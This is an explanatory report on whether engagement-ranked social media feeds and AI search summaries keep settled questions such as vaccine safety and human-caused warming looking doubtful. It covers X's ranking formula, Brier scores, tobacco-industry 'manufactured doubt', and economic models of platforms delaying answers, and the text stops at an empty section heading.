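# How AI-curated feeds and summaries affect uncertainty and shared belief on settled questions

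## What feeds and AI summaries do, and how shared belief is measured

A social media feed is a list of posts that software selects and orders for each user. An AI answer is text that a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of writing how to produce more of it) writes in reply to a question, either in a chatbot or as a summary above search results. People encounter both when they read about climate change or vaccines, where scientists settled some questions years ago but much of the public is still unsure or disagrees. Critics of social media suspect that feeds designed to hold attention keep the settled answers looking doubtful. Some people have the same worry about AI answers, while others expect summaries drawn from decent sources to move readers towards what experts think. Testing these claims requires knowing how each system works and measuring uncertainty, disagreement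 and dislike of the other side separately.

### How a feed works

The simplest design is a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Many experiments use it as their comparison. The large platforms have mostly moved to engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by the predicted chance that a user will click, reply, share, like or keep watching. Order matters because people stop scrolling before they have seen every post. Instagram reported that its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds in 2016, according to *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

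X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest case to follow, because the company publishes code for its "For You" feed. In the documentation, X (2026) describes each stage. When a user opens the app, the system looks up what that user recently liked, replied to and shared. It then gathers candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from a search across the whole platform, in which a model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, does the same for every post, and picks the closest matches. Filters drop duplicates, old posts and anything from accounts the user has blocked. A second model takes each remaining post and predicts fifteen separate probabilities, among them the chance that the user will like the post, reply to it, linger on it, mute its author or report it. The post's score is a weighted sum over all these actions:

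score = Σ (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights, which lower the score of a post that will probably annoy the user. The system then reduces the scores of posts by authors who would otherwise fill the feed, sorts the posts by score and shows the top of the list.

The weights can change which post ranks first, as an invented example shows. Its probabilities are small because users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts the system recommends, Narayanan reports. Suppose a user has a 1% chance of liking a plain explainer about vaccines and a 0.1% chance of replying to it, but a 0.6% chance of liking an angry post on the same subject and a 0.4% chance of replying. If likes and replies both have a weight of 1, the explainer ranks first, with a score of 0.011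 to the angry post's 0.010. If the weight of a reply rises to 10, the angry post ranks first, with 0.046 to the explainer's 0.020. Much of a platform's editorial choice lies in setting these weights. X published its weights in August 2026, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

None of the fifteen predictions concerns whether a post is true. The closest is whether a user will report it, but people report posts for many reasons. Farrell and Shalizi (2024) point out in *Bias, Skew, and Search Engines Are Sufficient to Explain Online Toxicity* that the objectives behind feeds typically include more than engagement. Cunningham describes in *Ranking by Engagement* how platforms add separate predictions of quality to catch material that draws clicks but leaves users with a poor experience. Ranking still rests mainly on engagement, and accuracy affects it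 indirectly, if at all.

Platforms rank posts by engagement largely because they can measure it. A company may want contented users who come back for years, but Narayanan argues that it has no good way to trace that outcome to showing one post at one moment. It can record a like or a skip within seconds. Engagement is also a commercially useful stand-in. Cunningham writes that in platforms' own experiments, users with engagement-ranked feeds kept returning at substantially higher rates than users with chronological feeds.

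In nearly every experiment that compares the two designs, switching to a chronological feed changes both the order of posts and where they come from. A separate comparison of platforms from the Knight First Amendment Institute found that only half of the posts eligible for X's For You feed came from sources the user had chosen. A user who switches to a chronological feed loses most of the posts from other sources. If the user's beliefs or feelings then change, the experiment alone cannot show whether the new order or the missing posts caused it.

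### How an AI summary works

An AI summary begins with a question the reader has typed. Google's guide for website owners describes this process for AI Overviews, the written answers that appear above its ordinary search results. The model generates several related searches, a step Google calls query fan-out. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, the extra searches might cover herbicides, removal without chemicals, and prevention. The search system retrieves pages for these searches, and the model uses those pages to write a single response with links. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. A chatbot that does not search can draw only on what it learned in training.

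For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. An Overview appeared for 13.7% of them. The rate was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and markedly lower for politically sensitive topics. Trending searches are not typical, so these figures are a poor guide to what happens when someone asks whether vaccines cause autism. Nearly 30% of the websites that the Overviews cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same search, so the Overviews do more than summarize those results.

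The same team split the Overviews into 98,020 separate claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. About 4.1% conflicted with their source. For another 7.0%, the team found nothing on the point in the text it could retrieve, though its software may well have missed support for some of those claims. Few readers will notice either problem. According to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's medical answers, AI Overviews have 2.5 billion monthly users, who click fewer links when an Overview appears and rarely check it against its sources.

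For shared belief, the form of the output may matter as much as how the system produces it. A feed shows separate posts by separate people, whether they agree or contradict one another. A summary combines conflicting pages into a paragraph or two in one voice, so its wording determines how much weight each side gets. If it presents both sides as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one, it creates false balance, and experimenters have studied how this affects readers. A summary can also state plainly which side has the evidence, which readers of a feed have to work out for themselves.

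### Which questions count as settled

A settled question is a factual question on which the evidence is strong enough that nearly all relevant experts give the same answer. One example is whether human activity is warming the planet. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, called the human influence unequivocal in its 2021 assessment. Another is whether vaccines cause autism. Researchers have followed hundreds of thousands of children in several countries and found no link.

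Settled questions differ from value disputes, such as whether a government should tax carbon or whether a school may turn away unvaccinated children. Evidence bears on these disputes, but two people who accept all the same evidence can still disagree because they rank liberty, fairness and safety differently. Settled questions also differ from open forecasts, such as the average temperature in 2100, which will be a definite number that nobody knows yet. A belief of 50% can be exactly right on an open forecast, but on a settled question it is a mistake, even if it sounds modest.

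In practice, questions in different categories can be closely related. The cause of recent warming is settled, but the exact amount of warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would bring is not, and a reader who hears a lot about the second can easily come to doubt the first. A settled answer can still be revised. The definition depends on the evidence and how the people who know it best judge it, so a run of good contrary studies would reopen the question but a politician's disagreement would not.

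### Unsure or divided

Uncertainty is how far one person's belief is from a confident yes or no. Disagreement is how widely beliefs are spread across a group, regardless of how confident each member is. The two are easy to confuse because a very uncertain group and a very divided one can produce the same poll result.

Two groups of people can both give a true claim an average probability of 50% while holding different beliefs. Everyone in the first group might answer 50%, while half of the second group answer 95% and the other half answer 5%. A yes-or-no poll would probably not distinguish the groups either, because people in the first would answer more or less at random and people in the second would split evenly.

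The Brier score does separate them. It is the squared difference between the probability someone gives a claim and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if true and 0 if false. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 50% to a true claim scores (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25, which is the first group's average. In the second group, those who answer 95% score 0.0025 and those who answer 5% score 0.9025, so the average is about 0.45.

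| What the 100 people answer | Average answer | Spread (standard deviation) | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0.25 |
| Half say 95%, half say 5% | 50% | 45 points | 0.45 |
| All say 5% | 5% | 0 points | 0.90 |
| All say 95% | 95% | 0 points | 0.0025 |

The scores in the top two rows differ because a group's average Brier score equals the squared distance between its average answer and the truth, plus the variance of the answers, which is the square of the spread. Both groups have an average answer 0.5 away from the truth, which contributes 0.25. The first group has no spread, so only the second adds variance, which is 0.45², or about 0.20. Agreement by itself doesn't make a group accurate, since the group in the third row agrees perfectly and has the worst score.

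What helps the first group, which is unsure, may do little for the second, which is divided. Suppose a clear explanation moves everyone in the unsure group from 50% to 80%. Their average score drops from 0.25 to 0.04. If the same explanation persuades only those in the divided group who already accept the claim, moving them from 95% to 100%, that group's average score hardly changes. If the two camps in the divided group instead talk and everyone ends up at 50%, their score improves to 0.25, although their average belief is no closer to the truth. The unsure group can't improve this way because its members already share the same belief.

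Two proposals for redesigning feeds differ on this point. Bridging-based ranking promotes content that wins approval from people who usually disagree. It is designed for people split into opposing camps, and they can approve of a post without changing what they believe about the claim. Intelligence-based ranking promotes content that should make a group's beliefs more accurate, so a measure like the Brier score could show whether it works. That score can only be calculated when the answer is known, which is one reason to use settled questions as a test.

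Affective polarization is dislike of the opposing political side, which is different from disagreement about facts. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate each side from 0 to 100 and taking the difference. A person who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55, but the gap doesn't measure what that person believes about the climate. Dislike and factual disagreement can each exist without the other. Two neighbours, for example, can argue about vaccines for years and stay fond of each other. So if a change to a feed makes people warmer towards their opponents, that alone isn't evidence that they agree more on a factual question.

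People can also be wrong about what experts think. To measure this, researchers ask people to estimate, for example, what share of climate scientists accept that humans are warming the planet. The error is the difference between the estimate and the real share. Someone can be 90% confident that humans are warming the planet and still think a third of climate scientists reject the claim. Expert agreement is a large part of the evidence most people will ever have on such a subject, so misjudging it can keep a question seeming open even when nobody has told them anything false about the science.

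### Where the worry comes from

Cigarette makers understood this long before there were feeds. In December 1953, according to Trinity College's *Fake News*, the heads of almost all the major American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Evidence against smoking was growing and had begun to reach the popular press, and the executives agreed to fight it with public relations. In 1969 someone at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson proposed putting defensive text into advertisements. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* quotes the proposal's best-known line, "Doubt is our product." The writer argued that doubt was the best means of competing with the facts already in the public's mind, and a way to establish a controversy.

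The tobacco industry needed the public only to doubt that cigarettes were harmful, not to believe they were safe. In a 1972 memorandum quoted by SourceWatch, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade body, described a strategy of nearly twenty years that consisted of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it." In the terms of the example above, the industry was content with a public at 50%.

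Outsiders first got a good look at this reasoning much later, when company papers came out through an anonymous source, Congress and the private files of a former tobacco executive. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) introduced a series of studies of these papers in the medical journal JAMA. In Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), the Stanford historian Robert Proctor complained that the companies were by then defending lawsuits by arguing that everyone had always known about the danger but no one had proof. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway brought the story to a wide audience in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), which followed the same tactics, and some of the same scientists, from tobacco to acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming.

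This is manufactured doubt, which is uncertainty about a settled question that someone produces on purpose because they gain from it. Feeds may be comparable in some ways, but doubt can also arise without anybody wanting it. Facebook's feed had an unwanted by-product, though it was outrage more than doubt. In 2018 the company began to rank posts by a weighted sum that it called "meaningful social interactions." The stated aim was to show people more from friends and family and less from brands and media. Narayanan recounts that in 2019 Facebook realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and that posts which provoked outrage and division were gaining reach. The ranking rewarded comments and reshares, and those posts were good at getting them.

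The distinction affects what would count as evidence. An accusation of manufactured doubt requires evidence of intent, such as the Brown & Williamson memo. A claim that doubt or division is a by-product of ranking doesn't depend on intent, but it does require evidence that people who use the ranked feed end up less sure, or further apart, than similar people who don't. The distinction is less clear when a company learns that its ranking objective has this effect and keeps it anyway, or when an outsider who wants to spread doubt writes posts to suit a ranking formula that wasn't designed to promote it.

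## The case that platforms gain from unresolved questions

A platform that sells advertising earns more the longer its users stay, and a user who came with a question may leave once it is answered, so the platform has a reason to delay answers. It can't withhold them forever, because people who expected never to learn anything useful would stop coming. *Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2022) models how a platform would best handle this trade-off. The model is the most careful version of the claim that a system built to hold attention delays answers, but it also shows that the resulting doubt would be limited.

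### A user who wants to decide and leave

The model has two players, a user and a platform. In the worked example, the user chooses between two actions, gaining 1 for the right one and losing 1 for the wrong one. Which action is right depends on a fact the user doesn't know, such as whether a claim about a vaccine is true, and the user initially gives each answer a 50% chance. The user also loses 2 per unit of time spent waiting. The user is rational in the economist's sense, meaning they update their beliefs correctly, understand how the platform selects information, and stop as soon as learning more is no longer worth the wait. The platform chooses all the information the user sees, and its income depends only on the user's attention, not on which action they take.

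The user can absorb information only so fast. Hébert and Zhong measure information in the example by the fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty that is zero when someone is certain and highest when they are at 50%. For a belief p, entropy is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Informative signals arrive at random, at an average rate α, and each one points to the right answer with probability p, which is its precision. The limit on absorption is

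α × [H(½) − H(p)] ≤ 1

The platform therefore cannot show signals that are both frequent and precise. When it uses the user's full capacity, the average wait for a signal, 1/α, equals H(½) − H(p), so more precise signals take longer to arrive.

A user who acts on the first signal can expect the benefit of a better decision minus the cost of waiting for it:

(2p − 1) − 2/α

Until a signal arrives, the user's belief stays at 50% and their prospects are the same as at the start. A user who was willing to begin is therefore willing to continue, however long they have waited.

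If the user could choose the signals, the best precision would be e/(1 + e), or about 0.73, and the average wait would be about 0.11 units of time. The user would gain 0.46 from deciding better and lose 0.22 by waiting, for a net utility of about 0.24. The platform benefits more from signals of precision 4e/(1 + 4e), or about 0.92, which take 0.40 units of time to arrive on average. The user then gains 0.83 and loses 0.81, but stays because the remaining 0.02 is more than the zero they would get by guessing immediately.

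| | Signals the user would choose | Rarer, more precise signals |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Average time on the platform | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Net utility to the user | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Users still at 50% after 0.2 units of time | 16% | 61% |
| Users who leave believing the wrong answer | 27% | 8% |
| Average Brier score on leaving | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The platform can go slightly further. At a precision of about 0.924, the average wait is 0.42 and the user's net utility is zero, so any longer wait would drive the user away. Hébert and Zhong prove that the platform's best strategy always leaves the user no better off than if they had never opened the app. Offering complete certainty would not work in the example, because it would take 0.69 units of time and reduce the user's utility by 1.39, more than the benefit of 1.

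The waste arises because users give the platform attention instead of money. If they could pay for information, the platform would sell them the signals they prefer, because those are worth the most to them. When it earns from their attention, it can gain more only by taking more of their time. This is a reason to expect a subscription service to treat questions differently than a feed funded by advertising does, although a subscription business may also want its customers to keep coming back.

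### Suspense before the answer

Hébert and Zhong distinguish two kinds of signal. A decisive signal changes the user's belief so much that they act immediately. A suspensive signal leaves them at least as unsure as they were at the start and still willing to wait. In the example, the user starts at 50%, the point of greatest uncertainty, so their belief stays there until a decisive signal arrives. If a user starts at 30%, one optimal strategy moves their belief back and forth between 30% and 70%, where they are equally unsure but lean the other way, until a decisive signal arrives.

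On a real feed, this might look like a run of posts that contradict one another, followed much later by one that settles the matter. *Attention Capture* (2022), which studies a similar problem, also describes how contradictory signals can make it worthwhile to wait for more information. Posts that made the user moderately surer would hurt the platform, because the user would leave with a decent answer before the platform had collected all the attention it could. Hébert and Zhong conclude that the best feed for the platform has mostly irrelevant items and a few highly informative ones.

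This strategy works only on people who are unsure to begin with. In the example, anyone who starts above 73% or below 27% acts immediately, because no information the platform could offer would be worth the wait. The platform in the model therefore can't hold the attention of someone who is already 80% confident that vaccines do or don't cause autism. Many people with firm views spend hours reading about the subject anyway, so they must be getting something other than help with a decision.

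### Unsure while watching, confident on leaving

The model predicts more uncertainty among people who are still using the platform. After 0.2 units of time, 61% of users would still be at 50% with the rarer signals, compared with 16% with the signals they would have chosen. If new users kept arriving, a survey of the audience could find widespread uncertainty at any time, even though every user eventually reached a conclusion.

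The model predicts that users stay longer than they would like and leave more certain. They hold beliefs of 92% or 8%, when they would have been content with 73% or 27%. Hébert and Zhong call this belief polarization and loosely compare it to going down a rabbit hole. But these extreme beliefs are well founded, since 92% of the people who leave with 92% confidence are right. If many users ask about the same true claim and each receives separate signals, they end up disagreeing slightly more, as the standard deviation of their final beliefs rises from about 20 to 23 percentage points. Their beliefs also become more accurate, with their average Brier score falling from 0.20 to 0.08.

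The platform in this model gains from doubt only while the user is watching, whereas tobacco companies gained from lasting doubt. It also earns the same whichever answer the user eventually accepts. Something outside the model would have to cause permanent doubt or systematically false belief.

### People who leave before the answer comes

Users may be interrupted before they learn the answer. *Getting the Agent to Wait* (Saeedi, Shen and Shourideh, 2024) removes the limit on how fast people absorb information, so the platform could tell a user the truth immediately and any delay is deliberate. In the paper's basic model, a user still leaves only after learning the answer for certain, because the platform can keep a half-informed user longer by promising the full answer.

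The pattern of delay depends on whether the platform or the user is more patient. If the platform values early attention much more than later attention, and the user is more patient, the platform says nothing until a set time and then reveals everything. If the platform is more patient, it steers the user's belief towards 50% and then reveals the answer at a random moment. It can do this without posting anything false. Suppose a user is 70% sure that a claim is true. The platform adopts a rule under which confirmation can arrive at any moment if the claim is true, but nothing arrives for now if it is false. A user who understands the rule gradually becomes less sure as time passes without confirmation. When the user's belief falls to 50%, the platform starts to reveal the answer, whichever it is, at a constant rate.

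Saeedi and colleagues then let the platform and the user start with different beliefs, each knowing what the other believes. This often leads to what they call catering to the bias, where the platform first confirms the user's favoured answer if it is true. A user who leans towards one answer puts a high value on a promise to confirm it. The platform thinks that answer is less likely than the user does, so it expects to have to keep the promise less often and to lose little by making it. Users who lean towards the right answer therefore learn the truth earlier than users who lean towards the wrong one.

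The wait matters if people sometimes leave for unrelated reasons, such as a phone call or the end of a lunch break. In a numerical example, 60% of users start out 65% sure that a claim is true, and the rest start at 20%. When the claim is true, 70% of the first group leave knowing it, compared with 30% of the second. When the claim is false, 80% of the second group find out, compared with 50% of the first. In both cases, the people who started on the wrong side are more likely to leave without the answer. This is a more plausible route to lasting doubt about a settled question than anything in the original model, and it requires only a delay and ordinary interruptions. The percentages depend on patience and interruption rates that Saeedi and colleagues chose for illustration, so they don't estimate how many real users are affected.

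The problem remains without personalization. Saeedi and colleagues also consider a platform that can't observe what each user believes and has to show everyone the same information. It releases information faster, because it can't keep both groups at their most uncertain, but the information is poorer and one group may leave with only part of the answer. In the same numerical example, when the claim is true, only about 25% of the sceptical group learn that it is, and about 60% still give it less than a 20% chance. The sceptics do somewhat worse than they would with a personalized feed.

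### Audiences that enjoy not knowing

In both models, users would rather spend less time on the platform but stay to get an answer. People often read about climate change or vaccines without having a decision to make, though, and they may enjoy following an argument whose outcome is uncertain. *Suspense and Surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015) models this kind of audience. It defines suspense as how much a person's belief is likely to move in the next period, and surprise as how far it has just moved. Someone else, such as a novelist or the organiser of a sport, decides how to reveal the outcome over time.

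A simple case shows why that person would spread the information out. Suppose the audience starts at 50%, will know the outcome after ten periods, and experiences suspense in each period equal to the standard deviation of its next belief. Revealing everything at once, as a spoiler does, produces suspense of 0.5 in one period and none in the others, which is the lowest total possible. The plan that maximizes suspense produces about 0.16 in every period, or 1.58 in total, more than three times as much. Under this plan, belief first moves to 66% or 34%. From 66% it will probably rise to 72%, but there is a 15% chance that it falls to 28%. These reversals become larger and less likely over time, and the audience learns the outcome for certain only in the last period.

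Some evidence suggests that people respond this way. An experiment in *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021), which used a card game based on blackjack, supported this definition of suspense. In *Unscripted drama*, Forrest, Tena and colleagues (2019) analysed close to 50,000 minute-by-minute observations of television audiences for English Premier League football and found that suspense and surprise explained part of the demand.

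The closest test of this idea on a large platform is *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (Li and Tuzhilin, 2026), which presents a recommender that favours items a viewer knows something about but not everything. In an experiment on a major Asian video-streaming platform, the recommender increased clicks, views and time spent compared with the existing system, and the company adopted it. This is good evidence that a platform can gain by making people curious, but weaker evidence that it gains by leaving their questions unresolved, because a viewer who watches the recommended video may well find out what they wanted to know.

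A settled question also offers little suspense. Unlike the result of a football match in progress, the answer on vaccines and autism has been public for years, so a feed can't reveal it slowly to anyone who has already heard and believes it. A feed could instead draw suspense from related matters that are still open, such as a lawsuit, a forthcoming study or a politician's campaign against the experts. Readers might then follow the subject because its politics are uncertain and come to think the science is uncertain too. Ely and colleagues don't model this confusion, because they assume the audience always knows which question a piece of news bears on.

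### A gain from discord itself

Unlike these models, *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* (Hirota, 2025) assumes that people's failure to agree is valuable in itself. Its model adds an outsider to a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate but each is tempted to defect. The outsider's payoff is the welfare the players could have had minus the welfare they get, so it grows as their cooperation fails.

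The outsider influences w, the weight each player gives to the other's payoff relative to their own. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 4 and mutual defection gives each 2, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. If w is below 0.25, both players defect. If it is above about 0.67, both cooperate. Between those values either outcome can last, because each player does best by doing what they expect the other to do. Hirota calls this range the fragile cooperation band. While the players are in it, the outsider can end their cooperation with fairly little effort. If the gains from cooperation are growing, the outsider may prefer to spend effort keeping the players in the band and wait until there is more to destroy. Hirota calls this rational stagnation.

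The model illustrates that a stable system can still be bad, but it does little to show that feeds work this way. Hirota describes the adversary as an analytical metaphor and suggests that an algorithm built to maximize engagement could follow the same logic without hostility. Applying the model to a feed requires assuming that disagreement raises engagement, which is much of what critics of feeds need to prove. The timing also fits poorly, because the adversary collects its payoff once, when cooperation collapses, while a platform earns advertising revenue every day. A company that profits from continuing argument looks more like what Hirota calls a vested interest, which protects its own income and is indifferent to the players' losses.

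### Where the argument fails

Hébert and Zhong test several of their own assumptions, most importantly that a single item can change a user's mind in one jump. If beliefs can only move gradually and there are two possible answers, the platform can do no better than give users the information they would have chosen, because a belief moving from 50% to 92% has to pass through 73%, where the user would rather stop. The extreme beliefs disappear and users keep the whole benefit of 0.24. Limiting the size of the jumps has a similar but weaker effect. If no post could shift a belief by more than ten percentage points, nobody in the example would leave more than 83% sure. With three or more possible answers, the interests of the platform and its users can diverge again, because the platform can supply information that holds users' attention without bringing them closer to a decision.

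Settled questions often have two possible answers, so the conflict between platform and user depends on how people change their minds. The conflict largely vanishes if views on vaccines, for example, shift slightly with each post. The original result is a better guide if people change their minds rarely and suddenly, such as after one documentary or one conversation with a doctor.

Two other assumptions matter less. If there is no limit on absorption and the platform maximizes time, the user in the example waits 0.5 units of time on average and still gains nothing overall, but always learns the truth before leaving. If the cost of waiting rises the longer someone stays, the main results hold under extra conditions, including a starting belief evenly split between the answers. Users who stay longer then leave with less extreme beliefs. Hébert and Zhong have not proved the general case, but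 they see no reason to expect a different result.

The platform in the model also knows exactly what the user believes and can plan a whole sequence of information around it. Real ranking systems are cruder. X's, for example, scores posts one at a time and doesn't predict whether the user has found an answer. Such a system could still learn to delay answers by accident, if people tend to close the app after seeing posts that resolve a question. Only audits of feeds can show whether real systems have learned this.

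A different objection is that users may not be rational. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a user with an impulsive side and a reflective side. When an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user automatically moves on to the next one. The reflective side considers leaving only when an item lacks that appeal. The platform in this model wants to make users happy but judges their happiness by how long they stay, so the result can be long sessions that users get very little from. People's regret about time spent on social media is therefore weak evidence that platforms withhold answers, because it could arise even if every answer were at the top of the feed.

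The hardest assumption to defend for settled questions is that the user has nowhere else to look. Knoepfle (2024), in *Dynamic Competition for Attention*, models several sources that each hold part of the truth and compete for one person's attention. In each round, the sources announce what they are offering, and the person either consults one or stops and decides. A source with no competitors eventually reveals all its information, but takes so much attention that the person gains nothing overall, much as in Hébert and Zhong's model. Competition changes this when the sources are substitutes, meaning each one's information is worth more if its rivals have revealed less. There is then an outcome in which the person learns everything in the shortest possible time, and each source earns attention in proportion to what it could add to the information from all the others. As the number of independent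 sources grows, the person learns the truth immediately, using almost no attention.

On a settled question, one source's answer is a near-perfect substitute for another's. People can learn that vaccines don't cause autism from thousands of doctors, encyclopedias and health agencies, or within seconds from a chatbot, so a feed that held back the answer would earn very little from anyone who wanted it. But competition between sources doesn't guarantee that people get the answer. Knoepfle also gives an example in which the interactions between sources stop information from getting through at all. And the person in that model compares every source's offer before choosing one, whereas someone who opens a feed to see friends' photographs and comes across an argument about vaccines makes no such comparison and may never look for the answer elsewhere.

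## The case that feeds reflect divisions people already have

The models in the previous section mostly assume that users want the right answer. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi assume instead that users want support for an answer they already prefer. In *Bias, Skew, and Search Engines Are Sufficient to Explain Online Toxicity*, they argue that such people would form large groups with distorted beliefs even if no platform ranked posts by engagement. Similarly, the philosopher Dan Williams thinks the views that alarm critics of social media were common all along, and that feeds mainly made them visible. If either account is right, changing the ranking would probably do little to change public belief on settled questions.

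### Looking for justifications

Farrell and Shalizi take their psychology from Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who hold that people reason more to justify what they already want to believe than to understand the world. People also find flaws in others' ideas more easily than in their own. A group can therefore reason well if its members disagree and have to answer each other, but a group that agrees from the start can convince itself of almost anything.

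Farrell and Shalizi then imagine that the internet had stayed roughly as it was in 2012, without machine-learning feeds. Anyone can still publish, and nobody has to reply to critics. A search engine ranks pages partly by how many other pages link to them and doesn't personalize the results. Someone who resents official advice on vaccines, for example, searches for reasons to reject it, finds a page and links to it. The link moves the page up the results for the next person who searches.

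Their mathematical model simplifies this process. Each morning, one dissatisfied person goes looking for justifications. With probability ρ, they join an existing group, and larger groups are proportionally more likely to attract them. With probability 1 − ρ, they find nothing that suits them and start their own group. After many searchers, the share of groups that have k members settles at

p(k) = α Γ(k) Γ(α + 1) / Γ(k + α + 1), where α = 1/ρ

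Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large k, the share falls roughly in proportion to k to the power −(α + 1), which is slow enough that a few huge groups exist alongside a great many tiny ones. The formula puts about 2% of people in groups of 100 or more if ρ is 1/2, 13% if ρ is 2/3 (the value Farrell and Shalizi use in their illustration), and 63% if ρ is 0.9.

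Before the web, people looked for like-minded people mainly where they lived or worked. Farrell and Shalizi represent this by splitting a million searchers into a thousand separate populations of a thousand, which are too small for very large groups to form. Dissenters then diverge in many directions and may partly cancel each other out. Search engines let dissenters find each other anywhere and also raised ρ, so dissent collected in fewer, larger groups.

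The argument shows only that search and self-publishing could be enough. Farrell and Shalizi say it doesn't make engagement algorithms irrelevant. Their model also takes the number of dissatisfied people as given and doesn't distinguish true answers from false ones, so it can explain how people who doubt vaccines find one another, but not why there are so many of them.

### The exchange with Matias

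Nathan Matias, who studies how algorithms and human behaviour affect each other, objected to the article before it came out. Farrell (2024) answers him in *Platforms, Polarization and Democracy*. Matias disliked the word "toxicity" because it has no agreed definition, and Farrell conceded that he and Shalizi should have been more specific. Matias also thought they were assuming that many small groups are worse than a few large ones. Farrell replied that they think a few large groups are worse, because deranged beliefs do more damage when they can spread at scale.

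Matias's third objection was that talking about polarization can be a way to avoid talking about racism, sexism and inequality. Farrell largely agreed that writers on polarization idealize an American consensus that depended on suppressing Black people and other dissenters. He still thinks a democracy needs some shared beliefs, such as the belief that a government that loses an election will leave office. Matias's objection is weaker for questions like whether vaccines cause autism, where the aim is accuracy and not political harmony.

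The last complaint is more serious. Matias called the model "compellingly simple" but misleading, and wanted it to draw on more empirical work. Farrell answered that it builds on a large body of psychology, but accepted that it is "severely empirically limited." He and Shalizi chose the value of ρ for illustration rather than estimating it from data, so the model can't show how much of today's division would exist without engagement ranking.

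A reader commenting under Farrell's post argued that a creationist who searches for information about evolution without personalization is at least as likely to find evidence against creationism as for it. Another commenter replied that a British library would have nothing on "why evolution is wrong", while Google leads straight to cranks. Both seem right. A search engine gives people who ask a loaded question the material they want, but they must have got the question from somewhere else.

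### Views that gatekeepers kept out

Editors and broadcasters used to decide which opinions reached a large audience. In Public Seminar's *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy* (2025), Williams argues that social media ended much of this control and revealed popular ideas that elites had excluded, often for good reason. He says that bad features of algorithms and platforms make popular content worse, but he thinks critics blame them for far too much.

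In another 2025 essay, *Scapegoating the Algorithm*, Williams reports that the political scientist Joe Uscinski and colleagues found no systematic evidence of a rise in conspiracy thinking in four separate analyses. American polarization began to grow decades before social media. Between 1996 and 2016 it increased most among older people, who used social media least. Over four decades, affective polarization fell in half of twelve wealthy countries, even as social media spread. Williams also relies on Meta's 2020 election experiments, in which researchers altered people's feeds and detected no meaningful change in political attitudes.

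These trends are good evidence against social media being the main cause of political division everywhere. They are weaker evidence about settled questions, because several of them concern dislike of the other side rather than beliefs about facts. Williams emphasizes a gap between elites and the public, but it is mostly about subjects such as immigration and crime, where the disputes are largely over values. He does cite a survey in which 20% of Americans said vaccines are more dangerous than the diseases they prevent, but a single figure can't show whether or how feeds changed it.

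Williams also treats what appears on social media as a fairly good guide to what the public thinks. Shalizi disagrees, though he too thinks critics overstate the influence of algorithms. In *The Distortion Is Inherent in the Signal* (2025), he points out that a small minority of users write a large share of posts, that a few accounts have most of the followers, and that people who write a lot tend to have unusual preoccupations. Suppose 95 people in a chronological feed accept that vaccines are safe and post about it once a month, while five reject it and post every day. Over 30 days, the five write 150 of the 245 posts, or 61%, so the settled answer looks like a minority view even without algorithmic ranking.

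Readers of such a feed might keep their own opinion of vaccines but misjudge everyone else's. In a January 2025 post excerpted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading*, Farrell wrote that social media doesn't brainwash people, and that the more important change is "to our beliefs about what other people think." He partly blames algorithms, which select the parts of the public that people see. Shalizi replied that even a mailing list would produce this distortion. If he is right, switching to a chronological feed would not remove it.

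### What people engage with when nothing ranks the feed

If users' tastes matter more than ranking, low-quality sources should do well even on a platform without an engagement algorithm. The best test is Mosleh, Allen and Rand's *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (2025). They collected almost 11 million posts with links to news sites from X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn, mostly from January 2024. They scored the quality of each link using ratings of 11,520 websites, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the judgements of fact-checkers, journalists and academics. Infowars is near 0 and Reuters near 1.

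The team compared posts by the same user, so that differences in follower numbers or writing skill between users could not explain the result. A user's links to the lowest-rated sites drew roughly 7% more likes and reshares than the same user's links to the highest-rated ones. Low-rated links did better on all seven platforms, and the pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order. News also did better on platforms that shared its political leaning, but neither conservative nor liberal news had a consistent advantage.

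The Mastodon result is hard to reconcile with the idea that ranking creates the appetite for poor sources. It isn't conclusive, because people on Mastodon can still reshare posts, and a burst of early reshares shows a post to more people who might like it. The effect is also small. High-quality links were far more common and drew much more engagement in total. The 7% gap seemed to come more from weak results for popular high-quality outlets, such as *The New York Times*, than from exceptional results for low-quality ones.

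Likes and reshares also don't measure what anyone believes. The ratings describe whole websites, so an accurate article on a poor site counts as low quality. Mosleh and colleagues also had to leave out Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, which have far larger audiences than most of the platforms they studied.

### A small audience for false content

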